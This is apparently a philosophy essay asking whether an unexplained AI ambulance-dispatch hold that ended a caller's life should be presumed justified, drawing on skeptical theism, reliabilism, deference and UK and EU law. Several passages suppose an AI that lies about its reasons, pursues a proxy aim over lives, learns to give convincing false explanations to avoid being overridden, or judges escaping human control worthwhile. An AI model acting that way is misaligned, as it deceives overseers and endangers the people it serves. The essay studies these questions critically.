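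Skeptical theists often support their claims about human limits with analogies. Wykstra compares people before God to a one-month-old infant before its parents. The infant cannot assess its parents' plans, so its failure to see a reason for some pain is no evidence that they lack one. He adds that more intelligent and capable parents tend to plan further ahead. If so, the more intelligent a mind is, the more often its reasons would lie in a future that the people affected cannot yet see.

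The comparison with an infant and its parents shows that when one mind is far enough below another, its failure to see a reason is no basis for concluding that there was none, but it does not show that a reason exists. An infant with cruel parents understands just as little, and the analogy is reassuring only because people picture loving ones. It also fits a dispatch system badly, because people build such systems, test them and read their records, and infants do none of this with their parents. An emergency service also rarely plans more than a few hours ahead, so if the system was waiting for something, the city will often know by the next morning whether it came.

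The chess novice baffled by a grandmaster's move illustrates the thesis about connections. It would be silly for the novice to conclude that the move has no point, because the player's title is evidence of skill. If a stranger made the same move, the novice should admit to not knowing whether it was brilliant or a blunder. The analogy therefore supports suspending judgement about an untested system and trusting only one with a known record of success. People can measure how often experts recognise a strong but strange move in chess or Go.

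A poker example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves a different limit. A player may know that it is usually wise to keep aces but not know whether Jones should keep one in this hand, because keeping it might mean breaking up four of a kind. The player understands the game but cannot see Jones's cards. Much of what puzzles people about an AI system may also come from missing information, which is easier to fix. After the accident, the investigators can recover much of that information by reading what the system's sensors recorded. If they still see no reason for the hold, they can no longer blame missing data, although they may still have missed what the data implied.

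Alston (1991), in *The inductive argument from evil and the human cognitive condition*, relies less on comparisons. He goes through reasons that theologians have proposed for suffering and argues that people cannot rule out any of them as at least part of God's reason. Similarly, a juror whose only evidence is a video that could show either the defendant or the defendant's twin can refuse to convict without believing that the twin did it.

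Because Alston says "at least part", it is not enough to show that no proposed reason would have been sufficient alone. The ambulance's brakes might have been slightly worn and the risk of a fire slightly raised, and together these might have justified a hold even if neither would have alone. Still, investigators can rule out many candidates altogether. A mechanic can find that the brakes were sound, much as a fingerprint could distinguish the twins. Alston's approach supports suspending judgement about the system only while such checks are impossible or have not been made.

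### Hidden reasons for deception

If people cannot rule out a hidden good reason for letting a caller die, they probably cannot rule out one for lying either. Critics make a similar argument against skeptical theists, saying they cannot rule out that God had a good reason to make a young Earth look very old. Skeptical theists answer that people can know about the world without first ruling out divine deception. For instance, people may be entitled to trust their senses until they get evidence against them.

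That answer works less well for claims that people can learn only from God, such as the promise of an afterlife. Wielenberg argues that the problem comes from the amount of unexplained evil in the world, combined with what he describes as the Christian God's record of deceiving people about future events, rather than from skeptical theism.

The city has the same problem if it asks the system why it held the ambulance. If the system reports a fire in a theatre, the investigators can go there and check. But if it reports a danger that has since passed without trace, they have only its word, and on the second view they cannot assume that it had no good reason to mislead them. Its explanation is therefore least useful when they have no other evidence. Wielenberg's point suggests that they should consider how many of the system's acts remain unexplained and whether they have caught it making false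 statements before.

### Asking a more capable AI

Wallace (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God*, argues that asking an advanced AI which evils are pointless would not help people overcome their human limits in the religious debate. An AI that could follow the world's causes well enough to answer would probably be as opaque to people as the world itself. God and such an AI would both be alien intelligences to them. Wallace also thinks an answer would not be enough, because for evils to be defeated, people would need a relational understanding of why God permitted them. Such an understanding of an inscrutable God seems out of reach.

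The city would face a version of this problem if it bought a second AI to audit the first. If the auditor reported that the hold was justified, and nobody could follow its reasoning either, the investigators would have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

But Wallace is discussing an AI that could make sense of all the world's evils, while the city needs an answer about one night. It is often easier to check an answer than to find it. If the auditor says that the system had detected a gas leak in a school, somebody can inspect the pipes without understanding how the auditor worked it out. The city can also test the auditor on old cases that the city already knows the explanations for. Wallace's argument is strongest when the auditor's answer points to nothing a person could check.

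Few philosophers have applied the case for suspended judgement to harmful acts by AI systems. Wallace's essay, which is about what AI implies for the problem of evil, was a runner-up in a short-essay competition held by the journal Religious Studies on how advances in AI might reshape debates in the philosophy of religion. Danaher's comparison is about AI systems that behave well but may be hiding something. The second view of the ambulance therefore mostly extends arguments that philosophers developed about God, and it relies on assumptions from those arguments that may not hold for a machine.

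### Suspended judgement without trust

People can suspend judgement about the hold without accepting that a good reason existed. Atheists and agnostics can accept everything that skeptical theists say about human limits. An atheist who does so thinks that Rowe gave a poor argument for a true conclusion. In the same way, an engineer who has found the rota error may be certain that it caused the hold and still think that the failed search proves little about whether anything happened to justify the hold.

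The view also gives people no reason to trust the system. Hidden facts can count against an action as well as for it, and an instruction that looks sensible may serve a bad aim. Nobody can assume that a dispatch system's purposes are good, as believers can assume of God's. An official who suspends judgement about the hold has no more reason to rely on the system than before the caller died, and may have slightly less, since even a poor search that finds no good reason makes it somewhat less likely that there was one.

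## The view that a reliable system deserves the benefit of the doubt

The dispatch system's past performance might give people a reason to trust it, which suspending judgement does not. Suppose it has run the city's ambulances for five years, and fewer patients die waiting than under the human dispatchers it replaced. The staff could not explain fifty of its earlier holds at the time, but they later found a good reason for forty. On the third view, the city should presume that the latest hold had a good reason too. It should keep presuming this even if nobody finds the reason, though positive evidence of a mistake could overturn the presumption.

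People already reason like this about some opaque systems. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high proportion are very accurate. Given this record, Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing that its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation, even if they haven't followed the network's calculations.

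### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call their version of this idea computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, so one lucky success is not enough. In Goldman's example, a good espresso makes it likelier that the machine's next cup will be good only if the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek argue that if somebody believes a result because a reliable computer simulation produced it, the belief is justified, even though nobody could check every step.

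Since people cannot establish reliability by inspecting the steps, they have to look outside the process. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with the real world, for the use people intend to make of it.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result.
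- **A history of successes and failures.** The techniques used to build the simulation have their own record in earlier projects.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range.

Their example of robustness comes from two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One modelled individual people and their contacts, and the other modelled whole populations linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak. The population model predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be affected, which the researchers traced to its less detailed representation of who meets whom.

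Of the four sources, Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which they think is weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. Unlike Goldman, they also require reasons for trusting the sources themselves, so somebody who relies on a verification procedure must be able to say why it is reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

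Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the account from simulations to other algorithms, and the city could try to apply it to the dispatch system. To test robustness, the city could give that night's data to a second system with a different design. If the second system also held the ambulance, the hold would be less likely to be a quirk of the first. But if both systems used the same faulty rota, their agreement would come from the error in the rota.

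Validation is harder. Biologists can compare a predicted protein with a measured one, but "hold" is an instruction, which can't be true or false. To validate it, the city would need to know what would have happened if the ambulance had gone, which it can usually only estimate. It can much more easily measure whether patients do better overall when the system is in charge.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

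Medicine often relies on overall results of this kind. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. But convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was wrong. London concludes that where people understand the underlying causes poorly, careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, some patients may die as a result.

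According to Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, the rationale is that people should judge machine-learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, argue that reliability gives people reasons to trust the results of medical AI. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which an AI has produced a cancer treatment that has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it, and critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course welcome it.

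The critics are probably right about the patient, but a good reason to use a treatment does not explain what happened to a particular patient. If one patient in a thousand dies of a reaction to an excellent drug, nobody infers that the death had a hidden justification. The death was a harmful side effect of a drug worth using, and the hold may likewise have been a harmful side effect of a worthwhile dispatch system. The system's overall results can justify the city in running it and the crew in obeying it without making it likely that this instruction was right. To judge how likely that is, the city needs to know how often the system's individual decisions were right, especially the puzzling ones.

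It may also matter that the dispatch system acts by itself. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Human decision-makers are opaque too

Colleagues might well have trusted the hunch of a dispatcher with twenty years' experience who held the ambulance and could say only that sending it felt wrong. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. People are frequently mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. People are also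 often poor at checking the reasons others give them. In one experiment, people were more willing to let somebody jump a photocopier queue if they were given a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies.

Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give the kind of explanations people give each other, such as which factors counted most. They think the standard should normally depend on the stakes, not on whether a human or a machine decides. They allow a stricter standard for machines if machines become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

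Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than that of AI systems. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect. AI systems change quickly and learn from different data for different purposes, and their hidden processes may pursue an instruction without regard to human welfare. A tired dispatcher might misjudge a call, but would be unlikely to leave a man with chest pain waiting because his case would worsen the shift's figures. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans.

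Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. This gives defenders of the third view a partial answer. The city would learn a good deal about how a system behaves by using the same one for five years. But if the supplier retrained it last month, most of that experience was with a different system.

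The comparison with humans may not help the system much. After a death, a human dispatcher who could not explain the hold would probably face an inquiry. Treating both alike could mean giving people less benefit of the doubt rather than giving machines more.

### Deferring to a better judge

Another argument for the third view is that overruling a better judge usually lowers accuracy. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference, the pre-emption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons" (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). A layperson who defers in this way still has other reasons but does not weigh them against the authority's view, much as a driver stops at a red light without considering whether stopping is worthwhile this time.

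The main argument for the thesis comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the system is right about whether to hold or send an ambulance in 90 cases out of 100, a dispatcher is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 34 cases, and the system will be right in 27 of those. If the dispatcher overrules the system every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 70, and if the dispatcher overrules it in a random half of those cases, accuracy falls to 80. The dispatcher does as well as the system only by always following it.

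Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People bet on green about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that always following the authority is a worse policy than following it except when what it says is highly doubtful. In the example, if the dispatcher overrules the system only in the six cases that seem most clearly wrong, and is right in five of them, accuracy rises to 94 per cent. To identify those cases, the dispatcher has to use the reasons that the pre-emption thesis sets aside.

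Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient trusts the doctor's expertise less than the belief that nobody should take so many pills. Lackey objects that this just amounts to weighing evidence. Thomas Grundmann, whose view Jäger summarises, answers that laypeople can reject an outrageous claim without judging the expert's subject for themselves. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that the claim has false implications for another subject. In the ambulance case, investigators might find that the system recorded the crew as both off duty and ready to leave in the same minute.

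Defenders of deference can still say that a better judge is most useful when its decisions are surprising. If dispatchers overrule the system whenever it surprises them, they will follow it only when they would have done the same anyway. Whether they should overrule it depends on how often it is wrong when they doubt it most. The city can measure this by asking dispatchers to record their doubts before anyone knows the outcome.

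Even a better judge can lack relevant information. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński was probably sensible to follow, although the instructor may not have known Bocheński's reasons for the original plan. A dispatcher who hears the caller's voice may likewise know something that never reached the system.

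Who is better placed to judge can also change over time. On the night, the system could compare every vehicle and call in the city within a second, so a dispatcher had good reason to defer to it. Six months later, the investigators know which fires broke out, when each ambulance became free and what the mechanic found. Raz's argument therefore applies better to a dispatcher deciding whether to override a hold than to an inquiry deciding whether the hold was right.

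Lackey would treat experts as advisers. Their opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else, and they should be able to answer questions about those opinions. In her example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. She may know that the diagnosis is true, but she cannot answer his questions about it, and Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it. A city official who infers that there was a good reason for the hold because there usually is one, and tells the caller's family so, would be in a similar position.

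### Unusual cases

A 99 per cent success rate may be weak evidence that a decision was justified if the decision looks harmful and nobody can explain it. Suppose that 9,900 of the system's last 10,000 decisions had a good reason and 100 did not. If 1 in 100 of the good decisions looks harmful and baffles everyone, and half of the bad ones do, there will be 99 baffling decisions with a good reason and 50 without. The chance that a baffling decision was justified is then about 66 per cent. But if only 1 in 1,000 of the good decisions is baffling, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. The better people understand the system's good decisions, the less its overall record supports the assumption that a baffling one was justified.

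Defenders can avoid this problem by relying on the fifty earlier holds that baffled the staff, forty of which had a good reason. Those holds are a much better guide, provided the staff established the reasons independently of the system. In chess or Go, the result of the game gives some check on a strange move, but a city has to investigate each hold. The fifty holds may also differ from the latest one. If nobody died after any of them, they are weak evidence of how the system behaves when a life is at risk.

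Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in another. A change of domain can be easy to miss. London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away people who needed it badly. London proposes restricting each system to the specific decisions on which people have tested it.

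In the ambulance case, the city would have to ask whether that night resembled the nights on which the system did well. The system might have encountered a football final, a flooded road and a new hospital entrance separately, but never together. Beisbart notes that computer scientists struggle to understand why some AI models perform exceptionally well on new data. Without that understanding, it is hard to predict the conditions in which a model will stop performing well.

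### Skill and aims

A reliable system may be pursuing the wrong aim. If the dispatch system maximises the number of calls answered per shift, a rise in that number shows only that it is good at this. Fewer deaths would be better evidence of a good aim, but not decisive, since answering more calls usually saves lives too. Answering more calls and saving lives conflict in long cases such as the caller's, so the system could have an excellent record and still hold the ambulance for a bad reason.

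AlphaFold 2 raises this worry much less, because people can compare a predicted protein shape with the real one, however the prediction was made. To answer the worry about the dispatch system, its defenders need a record from cases in which saving a life would reduce the number of calls answered. If the system has regularly sent ambulances to such patients, the city has some evidence that the system gives weight to their survival. Quick responses to minor injuries such as sprained ankles would not provide that evidence, even if there were a thousand of them.

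### The caller's complaint

Suppose the record is good in all these respects, and the system saves thirty more people a year than the old dispatchers did. The caller's family may accept this and still object that it does not justify leaving him to die. They want to know what was more important than his life that night, and they can't learn that from the system's overall record.

Defenders can reply that the caller benefited from the system too. Before anyone knew who would fall ill, it gave him a better chance of surviving an emergency than the old dispatchers would have, so he had reason to accept it along with its occasional mistakes. This is a serious reply if the system lowered the risk for everyone. It fails if he already had a weak heart and the system saves more people overall by routinely making heart patients wait, because the change then made his own chances worse. Even where the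 reply succeeds, it defends only the city's decision to use the system, and the hold may still have been one of the system's mistakes.

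## The view that an unexplained harm counts as unjustified

On the fourth view, the city owes the caller's family a reason for the hold. If it cannot give one that other people can assess, everyone should treat the hold as unjustified, even if a good reason existed. This rule places the burden of proof on the city, so a question that stays open is decided against it.

Criminal courts use a rule of this kind. If the prosecution fails to prove its case, the court acquits the defendant, whether or not anyone believes he is innocent. Similarly, a city official could think there was a 50% chance that something justified the hold, and still apologise to the family, pay compensation and record the death as a failure of the system.

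The rule is therefore different from the factual claim that no good reason existed. People can accept the rule whatever they think about the facts, including an investigator who suspends judgement and an engineer who trusts the system because of its record. Evidence about the night supports or undermines the factual claim, but the argument for the rule is that the city chose the system, keeps the logs and can find things out more easily than the family can.

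### Ministers who give no reasons

English judges were dealing with decision-makers who would not explain themselves long before AI became a concern. In the leading case, farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to the Milk Marketing Board, which set a price for each of eleven regions. Farmers in the south-east received 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west. That difference dated from a time when transport was much cheaper, and the south-eastern farmers thought it should be about 3.5 pence. Their representative raised the matter at fifteen Board meetings and failed each time, because most other members came from regions that would have lost money.

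The law allowed the Minister of Agriculture to send complaints to an independent committee of investigation, but he refused to send the farmers' complaint. They took him to court, and the case, *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food and Others* (1968), reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The minister's lawyers argued that he did not have to give reasons and that nobody could challenge a decision for which he gave none. Lord Reid disagreed. He said Parliament had given the minister a choice so that he could promote the purposes of the Act. If the circumstances showed that his refusal frustrated those purposes, a court could intervene whether or not he had explained himself.

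Lord Pearce went further, saying that if all the apparent reasons favoured one course and the minister took the other without explanation, "the Court may infer that he has no good reason". Lord Upjohn agreed that a court might sometimes reach this conclusion about a minister, as a public officer whose decisions affect the public. He did not extend the point to private clubs, which had expelled members without giving reasons and won in court.

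The judges' remarks about what a court could do if a minister gave no reasons did not decide the case, because this minister had given reasons. He had written that the complaint raised wide issues and that the Board's democratic machinery should deal with it. Four of the five judges held that these were bad reasons in law, since Parliament had set up the committee to deal with wide issues and with complaints against the Board's majority.

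The rule took its stricter form in 1989, in a case that the company Lonrho brought and lost over the 1985 takeover of the retailer House of Fraser. Lonrho was challenging two of the minister's decisions. According to his account in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, he had refused to refer the takeover to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission and would not yet publish his inspectors' report on it.

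Lord Keith's statement of the law appears in the Supreme Court of Gibraltar's *R. v. Minister for Trade and Industry and Financial and Development Secretary* (1990). He said that if decision-makers have no duty to give reasons, their silence supports a charge of irrationality only if all the other known facts seem to point "overwhelmingly in favour of a different decision". When they do, a decision-maker who stays silent "cannot complain" if the court infers that he had no rational reason.

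Lord Keith required facts that point overwhelmingly one way, whereas Lord Pearce had spoken only of reasons that "seem to point" one way. Lord Keith's conclusion, that the decision had no rational reason, is also stronger than Lord Pearce's, that it had no good reason, because a reason can be rational without being good.

The Gibraltar case shows how a court might apply the rule. A developer was building 84 homes with the help of a £4.5 million loan, and wanted the government to approve the loan's terms so that the interest would be tax-free. Officials refused twice. The attorney-general said he would not advise them to explain why, and a finance officer swore that the official responsible had never given reasons for any such decision. The judge found for the developer, partly because of this silence and partly because the developer's solicitors had never sent the loan document, so whoever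 rejected its terms had not read them.

The court told the minister to reconsider the developer's application properly, but it did not grant the tax exemption. The House of Lords had done much the same for the milk farmers, and Lord Reid accepted that the minister could lawfully refuse to act even if the committee sided with them. In both cases, the court found against the minister and reopened the question, but did not decide it.

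### What silence is evidence of

Lord Keith's rule resembles the access condition, but it concerns an official's silence rather than a failed search. That silence is evidence that there was no good reason only if an official who had one would probably have given it.

Suppose a hundred officials each made a decision that looks bad on the known facts, and ten of them had a good reason. If nine of those ten would explain themselves in court, and the other ninety have nothing to offer, 91 officials stay silent. Only one of the 91, or about 1 per cent, had a good reason. But if all hundred stay silent as a matter of policy, the figure remains 10 per cent. The official in Gibraltar had such a policy, so his silence showed very little, and much less than the unread document did.

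The rule is also partly about fairness, unlike the access condition. Lord Keith said that the silent official "cannot complain", presumably because he could have prevented the inference by speaking. This reasoning is closer to a burden of proof than to a claim about evidence.

This reasoning does not carry over easily to the ambulance. A minister who gives no reason knows why he acted and chooses not to say, whereas the city doesn't know why the system held the ambulance, and would be equally ignorant whether or not there was a good reason. Its silence therefore adds almost nothing to the failed search that the first two views already disagree about. If the system's supplier had tools that could probably explain the hold but refused to use them, a court could reasonably draw Lord Keith's inference against the supplier. In the ordinary case, though, anyone who treats the hold as unjustified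 has to defend the burden of proof directly.

### A decision without a reason on the evidence

The UK Supreme Court (2019) came close to applying such a burden when it ruled on the suspension of Parliament. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had advised the Queen to suspend it for five weeks, shortly before the UK was due to leave the European Union. The judges held that a suspension is unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it stops Parliament from doing its work.

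The government explained in its papers why it wanted a new session of Parliament, which opens with a Queen's Speech setting out planned laws. It did not explain why preparing for the speech should take five weeks. John Major, a former prime minister, gave unchallenged evidence that the work typically takes four to six days. Rowe had made a similar point about the fawn's five days of suffering.

According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, a Scottish court had already found that the suspension had an improper purpose. The Supreme Court's eleven justices left the prime minister's motive aside and considered only whether there was a reason for what he did, meaning a justifying reason rather than a motivating one. They found it impossible to conclude from the evidence that there was any reason, "let alone a good reason", and declined to speculate about what other reasons there might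 have been. They therefore held that the decision was unlawful.

The justices went directly from a lack of evidence for a reason to a legal verdict, without claiming to have proved that no reason existed. The fourth view would have the city do the same. A skeptical theist could accept every step, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether people would have recognised a hidden reason.

The UK Supreme Court required a fuller justification for this suspension because its effect was so extreme. Normally, the wish to begin a new session is enough to justify a short suspension, and the court said that judges should be cautious about a prime minister's political judgement. A city could draw a similar line, under which it would have to defend a hold after which a patient died, but not every hold that keeps somebody with a sprained ankle waiting.

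### Rights to an explanation

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges have required them where the stakes are high or the decision looks odd. A hold that baffles experienced dispatchers and ends in a death meets both conditions. *Reasons*, a set of Oxford University Press case notes for law students, includes examples on both sides. The Home Secretary had to explain to prisoners serving life sentences how he had set their minimum terms, and a doctor who approved giving a patient an antipsychotic drug against his will owed the patient reasons. But the body that regulates boxing did not have to say why it had refused somebody a manager's licence, and a dental college could not insist on reasons for its research rating because the rating was not strange enough to need explaining.

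European Union law is more demanding about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

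An explanation of this kind helps people find mistakes, but it may not reveal a justification. If the caller had survived and got one, he might have learned about the rota error, but not whether the ambulance was needed elsewhere. His family would find it harder to get one, because the data protection regulation does not itself cover the data of people who have died.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that dispatch ambulances. It is less clear whether the article covers a hold that the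 system ordered by itself, since no human then made a decision based on its output.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems until December 2027, so people may not be able to make much use of the article before then.

Neither of these rights makes an unexplained decision unjustified, so the fourth view goes further than EU law. A city that could not explain the hold might be in breach of its duty to explain, but a court would still have to decide separately whether the hold was wrong.

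### Why the city might owe a reason

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation*. She bases it on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning their ability to look after their own interests when an institution has power over them. People who know how an institution makes decisions can plan around its rules, and can object if the rules are bad or officials misapply them. The caller had no chance to do either. If he had known that the system tended to hold ambulances back from long cases, he might have asked a neighbour to drive him to hospital.

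In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Citizens cannot determine this if officials rely on a computer system that they cannot explain. On Lazar's argument, the city would owe an explanation to its residents as well as to the family, and it would still owe residents one if the family were satisfied or the caller had no relatives.

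Both arguments have something in common with the idea of public reason, which political philosophers associate especially with John Rawls. According to this idea, those who use political power over others should be able to justify it with reasons those people could reasonably accept, even though they disagree about religion and much else. A reason that nobody can state fails this test, however good it is. An official who defended the hold by saying the system probably knew best would be asking the family to defer to an authority they may have no reason to accept.

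These are good arguments for requiring a city to explain how it uses its power, but they give less support to treating every unexplained act as unjustified. Vredenburgh's argument is largely about rules and procedures. The city might satisfy it by publishing how it tests the system, what the system is meant to maximise and how residents can complain, and still be unable to explain a particular hold. To conclude that the hold was unjustified, supporters of the fourth view need a further premise. The most plausible one is that anyone who chooses to use a system they can't explain should bear the consequences when it does something harmful that they can't explain.

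### Good acts that nobody can explain

The main objection to the rule is that it would condemn acts whose reasons are real but beyond human understanding. A system that notices subtle patterns in thousands of calls might save people in ways that no dispatcher could follow. If the city treated all such acts as unjustified, it would eventually forbid them, and some of those people would die.

The harm this rule does depends on when the reason has to be available. In the earlier example, the staff couldn't explain fifty holds but later found a good reason for forty of them. If the city can give the reason afterward, those forty holds count as unjustified only for a while, and the main harm is some undeserved blame. But if the system has to justify each hold before making it, the city could lose all forty. Suppose each of the forty saved one life and each of the other ten caused one death. A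 rule that prevented all fifty would then lead to thirty more deaths overall.

Supporters of the rule can answer that the city knows about the forty good reasons only because its staff insisted on looking for them. If everyone had presumed that the system knew best, nobody would have compiled the record that presumption relies on. Suppliers also have little reason to pay for better records if unexplained harms have no consequences for them, much as the officials in Gibraltar had little reason to explain themselves until a court became involved. But a supplier under this pressure may instead build a system that produces convincing explanations, whether or not they reflect its actual reasons.

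It may also be possible to check a reason without fully understanding it. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands, but it proposes that AI systems doing consequential reasoning should state the claims a decision depends on in a form that other software can check. A dispatch system might record that readings from three smoke detectors in a theatre had passed a set level, and that its forecast implied at least four casualties. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still start from false premises or serve the wrong objective. The proposal would reduce the number of good acts that the rule condemns, but it would not help when nobody could break the reason down into checkable claims.

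AI developers face the same choice when they decide how a system should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. Anthropic wants people to be able to rightly trust Claude on the evidence they have, though Claude may have other evidence. Claude might conclude, perhaps correctly, that escaping human control would do good in some situation, and people might even agree if they had the same evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to stay under human control anyway, because people cannot yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell such a case from a dangerous one.

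This part of the constitution covers only conduct that would undermine human oversight, such as deceiving the people responsible for the model or resisting their attempts to correct it, so it is narrower than a rule about all unexplained harm. But like the fourth view, it makes what the model may do depend on what people can assess, and not only on whether the act would be right.

Anthropic concedes that a model that never escapes human control will not do so even when that would be ethical and good. The company hopes that the resulting losses will be small but admits they might not be. It accepts them because it thinks that building AIs that sometimes escape is too dangerous at present. This is reasonable while people have so little ability to check an AI's motives, but the case for it weakens as that ability improves.

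A dispatch system designed on the same principle would report the signs of a fire and let a dispatcher decide whether to hold the ambulance. If it could not explain its reason in a way the dispatcher could assess, it would send the ambulance to the caller, and people in the burning building might die.

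## The probabilities on which the views disagree

How many deaths such a design would cause depends on how often a hold is justified even though nobody can explain it. Three quantities determine this. The prior odds are the odds that a harmful-looking hold was justified, before anyone searches for a reason. The detection chance, v, is the probability that a search would find the justifying reason if there were one. The false-reason chance, s, is the probability that a search, or the system itself, would produce a convincing justification when there is none.

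### How a search changes the odds

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of two thirds. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. The posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by how likely the evidence was if the claim is true, divided by how likely it was if the claim is false.

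Suppose the investigators find nothing. If the hold was justified, the chance of this was 1 − v. If it was not, the chance was 1 − s, since the search might have turned up a convincing but false reason. After a failed search, therefore:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − v)/(1 − s)

If they come back with a convincing reason instead:

posterior odds = prior odds × v/s

A failed search counts against a good reason only if v is greater than s. If an inquiry would announce a convincing reason for six holds in ten whether or not there was a good one, the city learns nothing from its result. Yet the inquiry meets Wykstra and Perrine's version of the access condition, because it would miss a good reason less than half the time. This is no objection to them, since they offered the condition as necessary for good evidence, not sufficient. But investigators who want to rely on a failed search need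 to know s as well as v.

The following figures for the ambulance system are imaginary. As in the earlier example, the system is right 99 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of its sound decisions and half of its unsound ones look harmful. The odds that a harmful-looking decision was justified are therefore about 2 to 1.

To see what a search adds, suppose that 200 of 300 harmful-looking decisions were justified. If v is 0.1 and s is zero, the investigators find the reason for 20 of the 200. The other 180 make up 64 per cent of the 280 unexplained decisions, only slightly less than the 67 per cent that were justified among all 300. If v is 0.9 and s is still zero, only 20 justified decisions remain unexplained, alongside the 100 unjustified ones, and the justified share falls to 17 per cent.

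| Detection chance (v) | False-reason chance (s) | Chance of justification if no reason turns up | Chance of justification if a convincing reason turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 29% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 78% | 29% |

In the last row, surprisingly, finding no reason makes the hold more likely to have been justified, and hearing a convincing reason makes it less likely. With these figures, 20 of the 200 justified holds come with a convincing reason, as do 50 of the 100 unjustified ones. Most holds with a convincing reason are therefore unjustified, and most without one are justified. Something similar can happen with alibis, because an innocent person often cannot show where they were on an ordinary Tuesday, whereas a guilty one may have prepared an answer.

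A dispatch system could end up like this if its training rewarded it whenever dispatchers did not override its holds. It might learn to give neat explanations for the holds that served the wrong target, while its good holds depended on hundreds of weak signals that it could not put into words.

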